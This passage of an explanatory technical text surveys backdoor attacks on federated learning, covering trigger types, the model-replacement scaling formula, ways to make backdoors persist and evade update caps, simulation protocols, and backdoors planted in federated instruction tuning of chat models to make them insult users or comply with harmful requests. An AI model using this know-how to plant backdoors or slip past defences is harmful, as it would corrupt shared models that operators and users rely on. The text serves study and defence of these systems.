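Lighting can serve as a trigger too. *STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) simulates four agencies that jointly train a model to spot crimes in surveillance video. One agency labels crimes filmed in low light as normal, so that the shared model learns to overlook them.

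Edge-case triggers are inputs that belong to the model's task but rarely occur in training data. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) used photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks, and handwritten sevens labelled as ones, taken from a Swedish collection of digits. Few honest clients hold similar data, so few of them correct the mistake.

Several compromised clients can also split one pixel pattern among themselves. In this distributed attack, each client trains on images that contain only its own part of the pattern, and the attacker later shows the model the whole pattern. No single update reveals the full trigger (*FedSurrogate*, 2026).

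### Why averaging dilutes poisoned data

To insert a backdoor through data alone, the attacker mixes triggered and clean examples in every batch (the small group of examples used to compute each correction to the model). Bagdasaryan and colleagues put 20 triggered images in each batch of 64 when the trigger was a natural feature, and five when it was a pixel pattern. The clean examples keep main-task accuracy high and teach the model to react only to the trigger. The pixel pattern required 20,000 clean images because, with fewer, the attacker's model classified most inputs as birds, the chosen class, with or without the pattern.

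The attacker's own copy of the model learns the backdoor easily, but the shared model is harder to change. Suppose a model has one parameter, which has converged at 1.00 and would contain the backdoor at 1.50. The server picks ten clients and weights them equally. Because the model has converged, the nine honest clients return 1.00, while the attacker returns 1.50. The average is (9 × 1.00 + 1.50) / 10 = 1.05, a tenth of the way to the backdoor. With 100 clients and still one attacker, the average would be 1.005.

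Moving a real model a tenth of the way can have almost no effect. *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of one such submission on CIFAR-10, with ten of 100 clients training in each round. The attack success rate averaged 1.7 percent over eight pixel patterns.

An attacker who takes part in every round can get further. If the honest clients never changed the parameter, its value in the shared model would pass the halfway point of 1.25 in the seventh round and keep rising. Usually, though, honest training pulls the parameter back. If each honest client moves it a tenth of the way back to 1.00 in every round, it settles at about 1.26, where the attacker's pull balances that of the nine honest clients. If the honest clients move it only a hundredth of the way because their data barely involve this parameter, it settles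 at about 1.46.

An attacker that takes part in many rounds can therefore insert a backdoor without enlarging its updates. When Nguyen and colleagues let one such attacker take part in all 200 rounds, its success rate averaged 86 percent on CIFAR-10 and 97 percent on MNIST. The attacker supplied a tenth of every average, as one compromised hospital out of ten would.

### Model replacement

In model replacement, the attacker undoes the dilution by enlarging the update in advance. Let *x* be the backdoored model the attacker wants, and let all *n* clients in the round have equal weight. If the attacker submits the update $\Delta_a$, the server changes the shared model *w* to

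$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{1}{n}\Big(\Delta_a + \sum_{\text{honest}} \Delta_k\Big)$$

Setting $w_{\text{new}}$ equal to *x* and solving for the attacker's update gives

$$\Delta_a = n(x - w) - \sum_{\text{honest}} \Delta_k \;\approx\; n(x - w)$$

The approximation holds when the shared model is close to convergence, because honest updates are then small and point in different directions, so their sum is close to zero. The main weakness of the general result by Blanchard and colleagues is that the attacker has to know what everyone else will submit. With the approximation, the attacker needs to know little more than how many clients' updates are averaged.

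In the one-parameter example, *x* − *w* is 0.50 and *n* is ten, so the attacker's update is 5.00 and the submitted model is 6.00. The average is (9 × 1.00 + 6.00) / 10 = 1.50, which is the value the attacker wanted. A small error in the approximation changes the average only slightly. If each honest client had moved by −0.02, the average would have been 1.482.

A cap on the size of updates removes the advantage of scaling. With a cap of 0.5, the server shrinks the update of 5.00 to 0.5, and the average is 1.05, the same as without scaling. But the cap applies to each client separately, so three attackers among the ten would still move the model to 1.15. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested a cap, together with a little random noise, in rounds of 1,000 clients. With 50 attackers per round, the backdoor still worked well for some trigger sentences. Caps tight enough to stop it also greatly reduced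 the model's ordinary accuracy.

Some servers apply only part of each average, to keep training stable. If the server multiplies the average by a factor *s*, called the server learning rate, the attacker has to scale by *n*/*s* instead of *n*. In the original CIFAR-10 experiments, ten clients trained in each round, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues divided the sum of their updates by all 100 clients. The server therefore moved only a tenth of the way to the average, which is why attackers scaled by 10/0.1 = 100 instead of 10.

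The attacker doesn't need the exact factor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that smaller factors still gave high backdoor accuracy and that much larger ones did not ruin the model. Attackers can also train their updates to resemble ordinary ones, so checking for unusual size or direction does not reliably detect an attack.

### The founding experiments

In a study first posted in 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested backdoors in image classification. They divided the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images unevenly among 100 clients, and the server picked ten clients at random each round. Among the images they found 30 green cars, 21 cars with racing stripes and 12 cars in front of vertically striped walls. Only the attacker's clients held these images, and the attacker wanted the model to classify such cars as birds.

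For word prediction, the clients were 83,293 Reddit users with an average of 247 posts each, and the server picked 100 of them per round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a certain phrase with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

A single scaled submission in one round raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100 percent on both tasks and left main-task accuracy unchanged. The backdoor was not inserted when the single submission relied on poisoned data alone. One scaled submission could also insert backdoors for ten different trigger sentences, each with at least 90 percent success, and this reduced main-task accuracy by less than 1 percent.

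The image result rests on a narrow test. Bagdasaryan and colleagues held back three photographs for each feature and measured success on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them. High accuracy on those versions doesn't guarantee that the model would misread every green car. The effect of scaling itself is well established, however. When Nguyen and colleagues scaled a pixel-pattern backdoor by 100, average success rose to at least 98.9 percent on each of four image datasets. (Their figures for CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST are identical for all eight patterns, so one set may be a copying error.)

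Bagdasaryan and colleagues gave the attacker a fixed share of all clients and averaged backdoor accuracy over 100 rounds. On CIFAR-10, model replacement with 1 percent of clients matched the backdoor accuracy of data poisoning with 20 percent. On Reddit, model replacement needed 0.01 percent of clients to average 50 percent backdoor accuracy, and data poisoning needed 2.5 percent. The paper's introduction gives 0.5 percent for data poisoning instead, so model replacement needed either 50 or 250 times fewer clients, depending on which figure is right.

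These shares also depend on how long a backdoor lasts. Eight people make up 0.01 percent of the Reddit users. If the server picks 100 users in each of 100 rounds, it would pick one of the eight about once. To average 50 percent over those 100 rounds, the backdoor has to survive long after that one submission.

### Why honest training erases a backdoor

After the attacker leaves, honest clients erase the backdoor without knowing it exists. Their updates all serve the main task, and some change parameters that the backdoor depends on. This is an example of catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose an old skill when they train on a new task. *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) adds an explanation specific to fixed pixel patterns. The model has memorised a link between one arbitrary pattern and one class, while honest images keep strengthening the link between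 natural features and the correct classes.

In the one-parameter example, suppose the attacker has moved the shared model to 1.50 and left. If all ten clients in each later round are honest and each moves the parameter a tenth of the way back to 1.00, half of the displacement is gone after seven rounds. If they move it only a hundredth of the way, it takes 69 rounds. How long a backdoor lasts therefore depends mostly on how strongly training on honest data restores the parameters that carry it.

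That pull is strongest early in training. Bagdasaryan and colleagues inserted the same word-prediction backdoor at different points in a run of 10,000 rounds. In the first rounds, honest clients were all learning the same common patterns, so their updates were large and similar, and quickly overwrote the backdoor. Backdoors inserted after about round 1,000 tended to last a long time, because by then honest updates mostly reflected the habits of individual users and largely cancelled out in the average.

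An attacker can't choose when the server picks a compromised client, but may get many chances if the operator keeps training the model after release. Most later experiments, including those by Nguyen and colleagues and by Dao and colleagues, start the attack only after the model has converged. The backdoor durations they report apply to these late attacks and would be shorter for a model still in early training.

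The amount of retraining also depends on how far the attack moved the model. Fenaux and colleagues argue that a weakly inserted backdoor, whose updates stay close to honest ones, takes only a little retraining on clean data to remove. In one test, a single client out of 20 had planted a pixel-pattern backdoor in a CIFAR-10 model, and the server removed it by retraining on 2,000 clean images. Removing a stronger backdoor takes more retraining, which risks lowering the model's ordinary accuracy. The server needs its own clean data for this defence.

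### Why rare triggers last

Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the backdoor for green cars faded sooner than the one for cars in front of striped walls. They suspect that green cars look more like the cars in honest clients' data, so honest updates correct the backdoor more often. Similarly, in the text experiments, a backdoor with a common phrase and a rare ending ("like driving" followed by "Jeep") faded faster than most, though it still worked for more than 20 rounds.

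The word model's design made backdoors with rare trigger phrases last especially long. About 94 percent of its parameters were word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, and a client's training changes a word's embedding only if the word appears in that client's posts. If almost nobody writes about Astoria, the parameters for that word keep the values the attacker gave them.

Rare triggers also require smaller updates. To make the model complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", the attacker had to submit an update of size 53. Replacing "is" with the much rarer "tastes" reduced the size to 27. Keeping "is" but changing the ending to the rare word "palatable" raised it to 90. A backdoor is easiest to insert when it joins an unusual beginning to a common ending, and its smaller update is also less likely to exceed a cap on update size.

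A backdoor triggered by a phrase that honest clients seldom type lasts, but it rarely activates because the attacker's targets seldom type the phrase either. Pixel-pattern triggers avoid this trade-off because the attacker can add the pattern to an input whenever they want to activate the backdoor.

Backdoor accuracy can drop after an attack and then rise again without any help from the attacker, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10. They explain that the attacker trains in small steps and finds a backdoored model very close to the current one, surrounded by models that lack the backdoor. Honest clients take larger steps, which move the shared model away from the backdoored one. But the attack has already shifted the shared model in the backdoor's direction, and it often ends up in another region that contains the backdoor. Nguyen and colleagues also saw a rebound on CIFAR-10, while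 accuracy on their three other datasets approached zero. The CIFAR-10 accuracy began to rise after 20 rounds and reached almost 70 percent by round 100, so an experiment that stopped at round 20 would have wrongly suggested that the backdoor was almost gone.

### Hiding in parameters that honest clients rarely change

In 2022, Zhang and colleagues studied durability in its own right. They defined a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the last attack in which its accuracy stays above a threshold, normally 50 percent. Their attack, Neurotoxin, extends the idea behind rare triggers to the model's parameters by targeting those that benign clients' updates change little.

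In each round, most of the change from honest updates is in a small number of parameters. A participating client can see which parameters changed most in the previous round, and those are likely to change again in the next. The Neurotoxin attack avoids them and trains the backdoor into the other parameters, so later honest updates are less likely to overwrite it. This restriction makes the backdoor harder to learn, so it helps only if the share of parameters avoided is small.

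Zhang and colleagues tested Neurotoxin mainly on Reddit word prediction, with 8,000 clients, ten per round, and a cap on update size. In their main comparison, the accuracy of an ordinary backdoor fell below 50 percent after 11 rounds, while a backdoor inserted with Neurotoxin lasted 67 rounds. When 100 clients took part per round and one of them was compromised in each of 150 rounds, the ordinary backdoor lasted 56 rounds and the Neurotoxin backdoor lasted 154.

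Neurotoxin extended a backdoor's life most when the trigger consisted of words that honest clients use often. With a trigger of three common words, the ordinary backdoor lasted 78 rounds and Neurotoxin's lasted 123. When Zhang and colleagues shortened the trigger to one word, the ordinary backdoor lasted only 32 rounds, while Neurotoxin's lasted 122. A one-word trigger appears far more often than a sentence about Astoria, so this result weakens the trade-off between how long a backdoor lasts and how often it is triggered.

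Random noise reduces Neurotoxin's advantage over the ordinary backdoor. When the server added a small amount of noise to every parameter, Neurotoxin's lifespan fell from 70 rounds to 41 and the ordinary backdoor's from 17 to 13. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the added noise matters less in parameters that honest clients constantly change, which are already noisy, than in those they rarely change.

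Dao and colleagues showed that Neurotoxin works much better if all compromised clients train on the same poisoned dataset. If each uses its own data, the attackers choose different parameters to avoid, and their combined update spreads into parameters that honest clients do change. The same was true of Chameleon, another method designed for durability. An attacker who controls many phones could copy one dataset to all of them, but having to do so is an extra condition to consider when interpreting the reported lifespans. Dao and colleagues also found software errors that had inflated some published results.

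### Triggers that adapt to the model

More recent attacks adapt the trigger to the model. In A3FL and IBA, both from 2023, the attacker uses the current shared model to compute a pattern that already pushes images towards the chosen class, then trains the model to respond to it more strongly. A3FL also accounts for the difference between the attacker's local model and the shared one. IBA keeps the pattern faint and poisons only selected neurons.

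Researchers disagree about why such triggers should last. Dao and colleagues believe that a computed pattern resembles natural features of the target class. Honest clients need those features to recognise the class, so their training also preserves the backdoor. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, argue nearly the opposite, that a trigger tied to the main task is exposed to every change honest clients make to that task. Their method looks for a trigger that changes the model's output on an image as much as possible, and updates the trigger as the model changes.

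Computed triggers have performed better in measurements so far, but part of their success isn't due to a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, Dao and colleagues found that such a trigger acted as an adversarial example, fooling the model up to 60 percent of the time before any attacker had poisoned it. Honest training can't erase a weakness that no attacker inserted, and 60 percent is already above the usual threshold for counting a backdoor as still present.

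### How long backdoors last in recent tests

Dao and colleagues compared five kinds of trigger under the same conditions, using CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer, with 3,550 clients. A tenth of all clients were compromised, each with its own data, and the server picked clients at random. The attack began after the model had converged and ran for 300 rounds, followed by 300 rounds without any attack. The table gives the results for plain averaging. A lifespan of 299 means the backdoor was still working when the test ended.

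| Trigger | Highest success, CIFAR-10 | Lifespan in rounds, CIFAR-10 | Highest success, FEMNIST | Lifespan in rounds, FEMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pixel pattern | 70.5% | 263 | 67.9% | 48 |
| Distributed pattern | 46.1% | 0 | 0.3% | 0 |
| Edge-case | 50.5% | 0 | 94.0% | 198 |
| A3FL | 98.2% | 299 | 61.6% | 40 |
| IBA | 100% | 299 | 98.1% | 299 |

The ranking changes with the dataset. The A3FL backdoor was still working when the test ended on CIFAR-10 but survived only 40 rounds on FEMNIST, whose small greyscale images leave less room to compute an effective pattern. Edge-case triggers lasted longer on FEMNIST than on CIFAR-10, where their lifespan was zero. That zero is little evidence of how quickly the model forgets, because the backdoor had barely reached 50 percent during the attack. Dao and colleagues conclude that edge-case triggers generally persist longer than fixed patterns,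 which is supported by their FEMNIST figures but not by their CIFAR-10 lifespans. Distributed patterns never reached the threshold because random selection rarely brought the holders of all the fragments together.

The fixed pattern lasted 263 rounds on CIFAR-10, much longer than backdoors in other studies, and the server learning rate probably explains part of the difference. Dao and colleagues tested several rates and found that the model learns and forgets a backdoor quickly when the server applies most of each average, while a rate of 0.1 slows both. They used 0.1 as their standard value when comparing defences. In the one-parameter example, a rate of 0.1 would increase the number of rounds needed to halve the displacement from seven to 69. Bagdasaryan and colleagues used an equally slow server in their CIFAR-10 experiments, so conditions also favoured the survival of their backdoors.

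How long a backdoor appears to last depends just as much on the threshold for its success rate. Kaur and colleagues report that after an intermittent attack, the success rate of their low-light backdoor was above 25 percent in an average of 336 rounds, not necessarily consecutive, but above 50 percent in only two or three. Across all their settings, including continuous attacks, it exceeded 50 percent in no more than ten rounds after the attacker stopped. By another of their measures, the success rate settled below 25 percent after 120 rounds on average. A model without a backdoor would also miss some crimes filmed in the dark, so part of a 25 percent success rate may be ordinary error. The attacker was one of only four clients, held more data than any other, and took part in every round of the attack.

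*BackDFL* (Bouchiha, Blanc and Han, 2026) mostly studied training without a server, in which clients exchange models directly with their neighbours. With 15 percent of clients compromised and data divided unevenly, IBA succeeded 74 percent of the time, A3FL 52 percent and Neurotoxin 35 percent, averaged over 13 defences. It too found that a backdoor's durability depends on the dataset. On MNIST, nearly every defence removed A3FL's backdoor immediately. On FEMNIST, defences that only limit the size of updates left its success rate near 100 percent for all 49 rounds that followed. Backdoors may spread differently without a server, but the difference between these two sets of handwritten characters is a reason not to quote a single lifespan for an attack.

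An attacker who keeps coming back needs the backdoor to last only until the next visit. Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, turned this into a calculation. In their set-up, trainers take turns, and each turn is a single correction on one batch of images. A small pixel patch on CIFAR-10 took two malicious turns to insert and stayed above 50 percent success for up to 27 honest turns. Erasing it therefore takes 28 honest turns in a row. If a turn goes to a malicious trainer with probability *p* and to an honest one with probability *q* = 1 − *p*, the expected wait for such a run is

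$$\frac{1 - q^{28}}{p\,q^{28}}$$

The wait is about 32 turns when *p* is 1 percent, 181 turns at 10 percent and more than 500 million at 50 percent. The formula favours the attacker because it assumes that one malicious turn fully restores the backdoor. Still, honest training alone did not protect the model when Seddik and colleagues gave half of the turns to malicious trainers. The success rate was 99.5 percent in a run of 10,000 turns.

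The same calculation gives lower and upper limits on the share of time that the backdoor works in the long run. The lower limit assumes that an honest turn wipes out a half-finished insertion, and the upper limit assumes that it does no damage. The backdoor works between 0.3 and 25 percent of the time if 1 percent of turns are malicious, and between 64 and 95 percent of the time if 10 percent are. These figures don't carry over directly to federated learning, where averaging would weaken each malicious turn and a round contains many corrections. But they illustrate how a backdoor that fades within a few dozen steps can be present almost all the time if the attacker takes part often enough.

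## How is an attack simulated, step by step?

In nearly all the experiments described so far, a single program on the researchers' own computers did the work of the server and all the clients. A typical backdoor experiment on CIFAR-10 goes as follows.

1. The experimenter chooses a dataset and a model. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images, and a common model for it is ResNet-18, a standard image classifier. The test images play no part in training.
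2. The program divides the training images among *N* = 100 simulated clients, usually unevenly, with an average of 500 each. A simulated client is little more than a list of images.
3. The program marks ten clients at random as compromised, so *M* is 10 percent. In a label-flipping experiment, it would also change those clients' labels at this point.
4. At the start of each round, the program picks *n* = 10 of the 100 clients at random. On average one of them is compromised, but about a third of rounds include no attacker.
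5. Each picked client trains its own copy of the shared model, for example with five passes over its images in batches of 64. Compromised clients also add the trigger to some images in each batch and relabel them as the attacker's chosen class.
6. The program averages the ten updates and applies the result to the shared model. To test a defence, the experimenter replaces the average with another aggregation rule.
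7. The program measures main-task accuracy on the test images and the attack success rate on copies that contain the trigger, then returns to step 4. A run usually lasts several hundred rounds.
8. The experimenter repeats the run without an attacker, then repeats both versions with new random seeds.

The client numbers and the training settings in step 5 come from *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). Such a run needs little computing power, because ten clients that each process 500 images five times handle 25,000 images per round, half as many as one pass through the whole training set. Earlier benchmark programs trained the clients one after another. Dao and colleagues trained them in parallel on four graphics cards, and a round with 100 clients took less than a seventh as long as with the benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues.

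A random seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices. Here it determines how the images are split, which clients are compromised and which ones train in each round. An attacked run and an honest run with the same seed share these choices, so the attack explains most of the difference between them. Repeating the experiment with new seeds shows how much the result depends on chance. In the sketch-recognition experiment described earlier, three compromised clients did more damage than five because of which drawings they held, and a single run would not have revealed this.

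The dataset chosen in step 1 can largely determine the outcome. Khan and colleagues tested a strong model-poisoning attack by 20 percent of clients on a server using the trimmed mean. The attack lowered accuracy by less than 1 percent on MNIST and by 50 percent on CIFAR-10. A defence may therefore appear to work on MNIST only because the attack would have done little damage anyway. About 30 percent of the 50 defence papers the researchers surveyed tested only on MNIST.

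The training method in step 5 also affects how much damage an attack does. About 40 percent of the surveyed papers had each client make one correction per round instead of several passes over its data. Training then takes many more rounds, which gives the attacker more time. In an earlier MNIST study that trained this way for 2,000 rounds, an attack lowered accuracy from 96 to 81 percent. Khan and colleagues used several corrections per round and finished training in 50 rounds, and the same attack lowered accuracy only from 98 to 96 percent.

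### Dividing the data among clients

Simulations usually create uneven clients with a Dirichlet split. For each class, the program uses a Dirichlet distribution to draw random shares that add up to one, one share per client, and hands out the images accordingly. Suppose three clients, Anna, Ben and Carl, divide 100 dog images and 100 cat images. If the draw for dogs is 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and the draw for cats is 0.10, 0.15 and 0.75, Anna gets 70 dogs and 10 cats, Ben gets 25 dogs and 15 cats, and Carl gets 5 dogs and 75 cats. The clients differ both in their mix of classes and in how much data they hold.

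A parameter, α, controls how uneven the draws are. A client's share of a class averages 1/*N*, with variance

$$\frac{N-1}{N^2(N\alpha+1)}$$

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so 100 clients hold an average of 50 images each from every class. The table shows how widely the clients' counts vary around that average.

| α | Standard deviation, in images | Clients expected to have none of a given class |
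|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 150 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 70 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 52 | 3% |
| 100 | 5 | 0% |

Dao and colleagues found Dirichlet parameters of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 in published attacks. Lowering the parameter from 0.9 to 0.5 changes the clients' data much less than lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1, so a defence shown to work at 0.9 and 0.5 has not yet been tested on very uneven data. About half of the papers surveyed by Khan and colleagues used evenly mixed data, which is the easiest case to defend.

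Two methods of splitting data among clients can both produce "non-IID data" but lead to different conclusions. Khan and colleagues compared the Dirichlet split with a popular alternative that assigns clients to groups and gives each group extra images of one class. Clients in the grouped split are almost equal in size, usually hold every class, and closely resemble others in their group. On Fashion-MNIST, with both splits at their most uneven settings, accuracy without an attack was 84 percent for the grouped split and 86 percent for the Dirichlet split. Under attack, with the server using the trimmed mean, accuracy was 75 percent for the grouped split and 59 percent for the Dirichlet split. The comparison is rough because the two methods have no common scale of unevenness, but the 16-point gap is larger than many reported differences between defences.

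Some datasets come already divided among clients. FEMNIST is divided by writer and Reddit by user. The version of FEMNIST that Dao and colleagues used has 62 classes of characters and an average of about 227 characters per writer, and their server picked 30 writers per round. Clients divided this way can hold very little data. In Sentiment140, a collection of tweets labelled as positive or negative, 660,120 users average fewer than three tweets each.

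A Dirichlet split reproduces only part of this variety. It varies how many dog photographs each client holds, but draws them all from the same pool. In data split by user, the examples themselves also differ between clients, because each FEMNIST writer has their own handwriting and each Reddit user has favourite words and subjects. These differences may make an attacker's update harder to pick out among honest ones. Khan and colleagues still prefer Dirichlet to the grouped split for datasets that have no natural owners, because its clients vary in size and number of classes much as real ones do.

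### How published experiments differ

Dao and colleagues built the BackFed benchmark because attack papers had used such different set-ups that nobody could compare their results. The table lists four of the set-up choices.

| Choice | Published versions | BackFed's main tests |
|---|---|---|
| When attackers take part | In one round; at fixed intervals; in every round of a window | Whenever the server happens to pick them during a window |
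| Averaging | Weighted by amount of data; unweighted | Unweighted |
| Attackers' data | One shared dataset; separate datasets | Separate datasets |
| Dirichlet parameter | 0.2; 0.5; 0.9 | 0.5 |

The timing of the attack makes a large difference. Under plain averaging on CIFAR-10, a fixed pixel pattern had a success rate of 99.4 percent when all the compromised clients attacked in the same round with scaled-up updates. When they sent unscaled updates in whichever rounds the server picked them, success averaged 58.2 percent over the last 30 rounds of the attack. Scaling explains part of this gap, but timing alone can determine whether an attack that needs coordination works. The distributed attack had failed under random selection, but it became stronger and lasted longer when Dao and colleagues let all the attackers take part together, as in the original experiment.

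Weighting matters most when clients hold different amounts of data, as they do after a Dirichlet split. Suppose the ten clients in a round hold 5,000 images in total, 1,000 of them the attacker's. The attacker's update gets 20 percent of the weight if the server weights clients by number of images, and 10 percent if it weights them equally. Two papers that both report plain averaging with one attacker in ten can therefore give that attacker different amounts of influence.

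An attack can be much more effective when the compromised clients share one dataset, as happened with Neurotoxin. Dao and colleagues consider separate datasets more realistic because compromised clients start out as ordinary participants with their own data.

BackFed's main protocol, used in the earlier comparison of five triggers, compromises 10 percent of clients and runs 300 rounds with the attack, then 300 without it. Each compromised client poisons 20 of the 64 examples in every batch, so about 3 percent of all training examples are poisoned. Before the attack on CIFAR-10, 2,000 rounds of honest training brought ResNet-18 to 74 percent accuracy. The pixel patterns are 5 by 5 on CIFAR-10 and 4 by 4 on FEMNIST. Before testing a defence, the server trains honestly under the new aggregation rule for a further 15 percent of the original training time, because a sudden change of rule could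 disturb the model on its own.

Few simulations include slow or badly connected devices. Chen, Zhao and colleagues gave slower clients less training, let some uploads fail and divided the data unevenly. In idealised conditions, several backdoor attacks came close to complete success on many datasets. In the more realistic conditions, the results depended strongly on the dataset, although several attacks still worked well on CIFAR-10 and two text datasets. Because the researchers changed the data, the devices and the connections all at once, we can't tell which of these changes weakened the attacks.

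### Errors in attack code

Dao and colleagues also found programming errors in published attacks. The most common error, present in most of the attack code they examined, was adding the trigger after normalisation. This step rescales an image's pixel values before they are passed to the model. A real attacker edits the image itself, so the trigger has to be added before normalisation.

Adding the trigger after normalisation can give it pixel values that no image file could contain. Suppose pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and normalisation subtracts 0.5 and divides by 0.5, so black becomes −1 and white becomes +1. A trigger pixel set to +2 after this step corresponds to an original value of 1.5, which is brighter than white. The model may learn to recognise that pixel more easily than any real one.

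The code for A3FL had a related fault. It let poisoned images range from −2 to 2, although inputs should have stayed between 0 and 1. When Dao and colleagues corrected this, the attack became significantly less effective. Even so, A3FL was one of the two most successful triggers on CIFAR-10 in BackFed's tests.

The code for another attack, 3DFed, miscalculated distances between groups of updates in the defence the attack was tested against. This made the defence much worse at detecting bad updates, so the attack appeared stealthier than it was.

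Neurotoxin's code trained and tested the backdoor on the same data. A model can memorise its training examples, so high success on them doesn't show that the trigger works on new inputs. Dao and colleagues don't report how much this raised the published figures. If the ordinary backdoor in the same comparison had the same advantage, Neurotoxin's backdoor may still last longer, but the exact numbers of rounds are less reliable.

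### What each measure hides

As the dog-to-cat attack showed, overall accuracy can hide the loss of a whole class. Per-class recall matters even more when some classes are much larger than others.

Overall accuracy can hide the damage from an attack when classes are imbalanced. Khan and colleagues removed 90 percent of the images from nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. Under attack, overall accuracy was 48 percent, compared with 43 percent in the same experiment with balanced classes. But the average of the ten per-class accuracies was only 27 percent. The overall figure was higher than this average because the largest class, which made up more than half of the images, withstood the attack fairly well.

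Accuracy averaged over all clients does not show how much it varies between them. On FEMNIST, an attack lowered the shared model's average accuracy from 82 to 66 percent, and accuracy for most clients ended up below 66 percent. Only 4 percent of the surveyed papers reported results for individual clients.

The attack success rate in the last round depends on when the experimenter stops. Suppose the rates in the last ten rounds of a 100-round run are 20, 85, 30, 90, 25, 80, 15, 75, 40 and 95 percent. The last-round rate is 95 percent, but stopping one round earlier would have given 40. Chen, Zhao and colleagues propose reporting the average and standard deviation over the last tenth of the run. Here the average is 55.5 percent and the standard deviation is 30.5 points, so the backdoor works about half the time and its success varies widely from round to round.

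The highest success rate in any round overstates the attack's success even more, and it can only rise as the run gets longer. Against one robust aggregation rule in BackFed, a fixed pixel pattern peaked at 100 percent but averaged 11.3 percent over the last 30 rounds of the attack. That average also misses what happened afterward. The same backdoor had a reported lifespan of 97 rounds above 50 percent after the attack ended, so its success rate must have risen again after the attackers left.

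A high success rate also means less if the model has become useless for its main task. On a dataset of shopping records, Chen, Zhao and colleagues found that one level of poisoning gave the distributed attack a high average success rate but made ordinary accuracy collapse. An operator would notice such an attack immediately.

### Simulating attacks on language models

Text models that choose from a fixed set of answers need few changes to this procedure. Dao and colleagues had attackers add a fixed sentence to the start of tweets and change the labels to "positive". For next-word prediction, they reused the phrase about pasta from Astoria, with its last word as the label. With 10 percent of clients compromised and their updates scaled up, the attack success rate stayed above 95 percent on both tasks through 200 rounds of attack and the 200 rounds after.

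Several organisations can adapt a chat model together through federated instruction tuning, in which each trains the model on its own pairs of requests and good answers. Sending the entire model back and forth would be slow, so clients usually train only a small set of added parameters, a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FedGraph*, simulated ten clients that trained and exchanged about 17 million parameters added to the roughly 6.7 billion in the Llama 2 chat model. All ten clients took part in every round, so the set-up resembles cross-silo training.

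An instruction dataset has no class labels to flip, so the attack in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning* (Ye, Chai and colleagues, 2024) uses harmful answers instead. Honest clients train the model to refuse harmful requests, while compromised clients train it to comply with them, without using a trigger. The attack reduced the safety rate, the share of harmful requests that the model handles safely, by as much as 70 percent. Compromised updates are hard to tell from honest ones because honest clients also train the model to answer requests directly and in detail.

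A Dirichlet split needs categories. Because the texts had no classes, Chen, Xu and colleagues sorted them into five groups by length and split those groups among clients, with α at 0.9. The clients' texts then differ in length, but not necessarily in subject or writing style. Texts from two organisations such as a bank and a hospital would differ far more.

For backdoors, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, define success through two requirements. If *f* is the model, $x_i$ a request, $y_i$ its proper answer, Δ the trigger and $y'$ the attacker's chosen output, then

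$$f(x_i) = y_i \qquad \text{and} \qquad f(x_i \oplus \Delta) = y'$$

where ⊕ means inserting the trigger into the request. The trigger can be an invented word, a phrase such as "Current year: 2024", or several words that must all appear together. The output may be a fixed text or a type of behaviour, such as refusing or insulting the user.

When a backdoor is meant to produce a behaviour, the experimenter has to measure how often the behaviour appears both with and without the trigger, because the model may show it anyway. Chen, Xu and colleagues did this in tests where up to four of the ten clients were compromised and poisoned half of their data. The table gives their results for Llama 2 under plain averaging, with the invented word "BadMagic" as the trigger.

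| Attacker's chosen behaviour | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Insulting the user | 0% | 71% |
| Refusing a harmless request | 0% | 50% |
| Complying with a harmful request | 44% | 48% |
| Calling a film review negative | 51% | 73% |

The first two rows show clear backdoors. In the third, the trigger made a difference of only four points, which is well within chance for tests of about 100 requests each. The attack had weakened the model's refusals in general, much as in the experiments of Ye and colleagues, but the 48 percent alone would have looked like a backdoor. The 51 percent in the last row probably reflects reviews that really were negative. Experiments with images leave such cases out of the test.

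Main-task accuracy is harder to replace. Chen, Xu and colleagues used several measures of text quality, including perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. With plain averaging, perplexity was about 256,000, whereas a model that guessed at random among the 32,000 word pieces in Llama 2's vocabulary would score 32,000. Either the model had lost much of its ability to write or the measurement was faulty, so these figures can't show that the attack left ordinary behaviour intact.

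Their conclusion that uneven data make the attacks more effective also needs caution. In their table, the average success rate under plain averaging was lower with uneven data (56 percent at α = 0.1) than with almost even data (73 percent at α = 100), though much of the difference comes from one of the five triggers.

Poisoned examples can also reach a model through honest clients, because companies collect training data from users and public websites, where an attacker can plant poisoned text. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) simulated this with ten honest clients that answered trivia questions. The trigger was either a rare string of letters or the ordinary word "Firstly". Attack success rates ranged from 93 to almost 100 percent when 10 percent of every client's data were poisoned, and exceeded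 70 percent when 2 percent were.

The attack also succeeded more often when more clients held poisoned examples. With 10 percent of the data poisoned at one of the ten clients, or 1 percent of the total, the attack succeeded less than 1 percent of the time. With four such clients, or 4 percent of the total, it succeeded more than 60 percent of the time. Zhao, Hu and Liu varied the number of clients and the total amount of poison together, so the test doesn't separate the two effects. These clients were all honest, and the attacker didn't need to control any of them. The attacker share *M* therefore cannot describe the strength of such an attack, and an experiment has to report the share of poisoned examples and how they were spread across clients.

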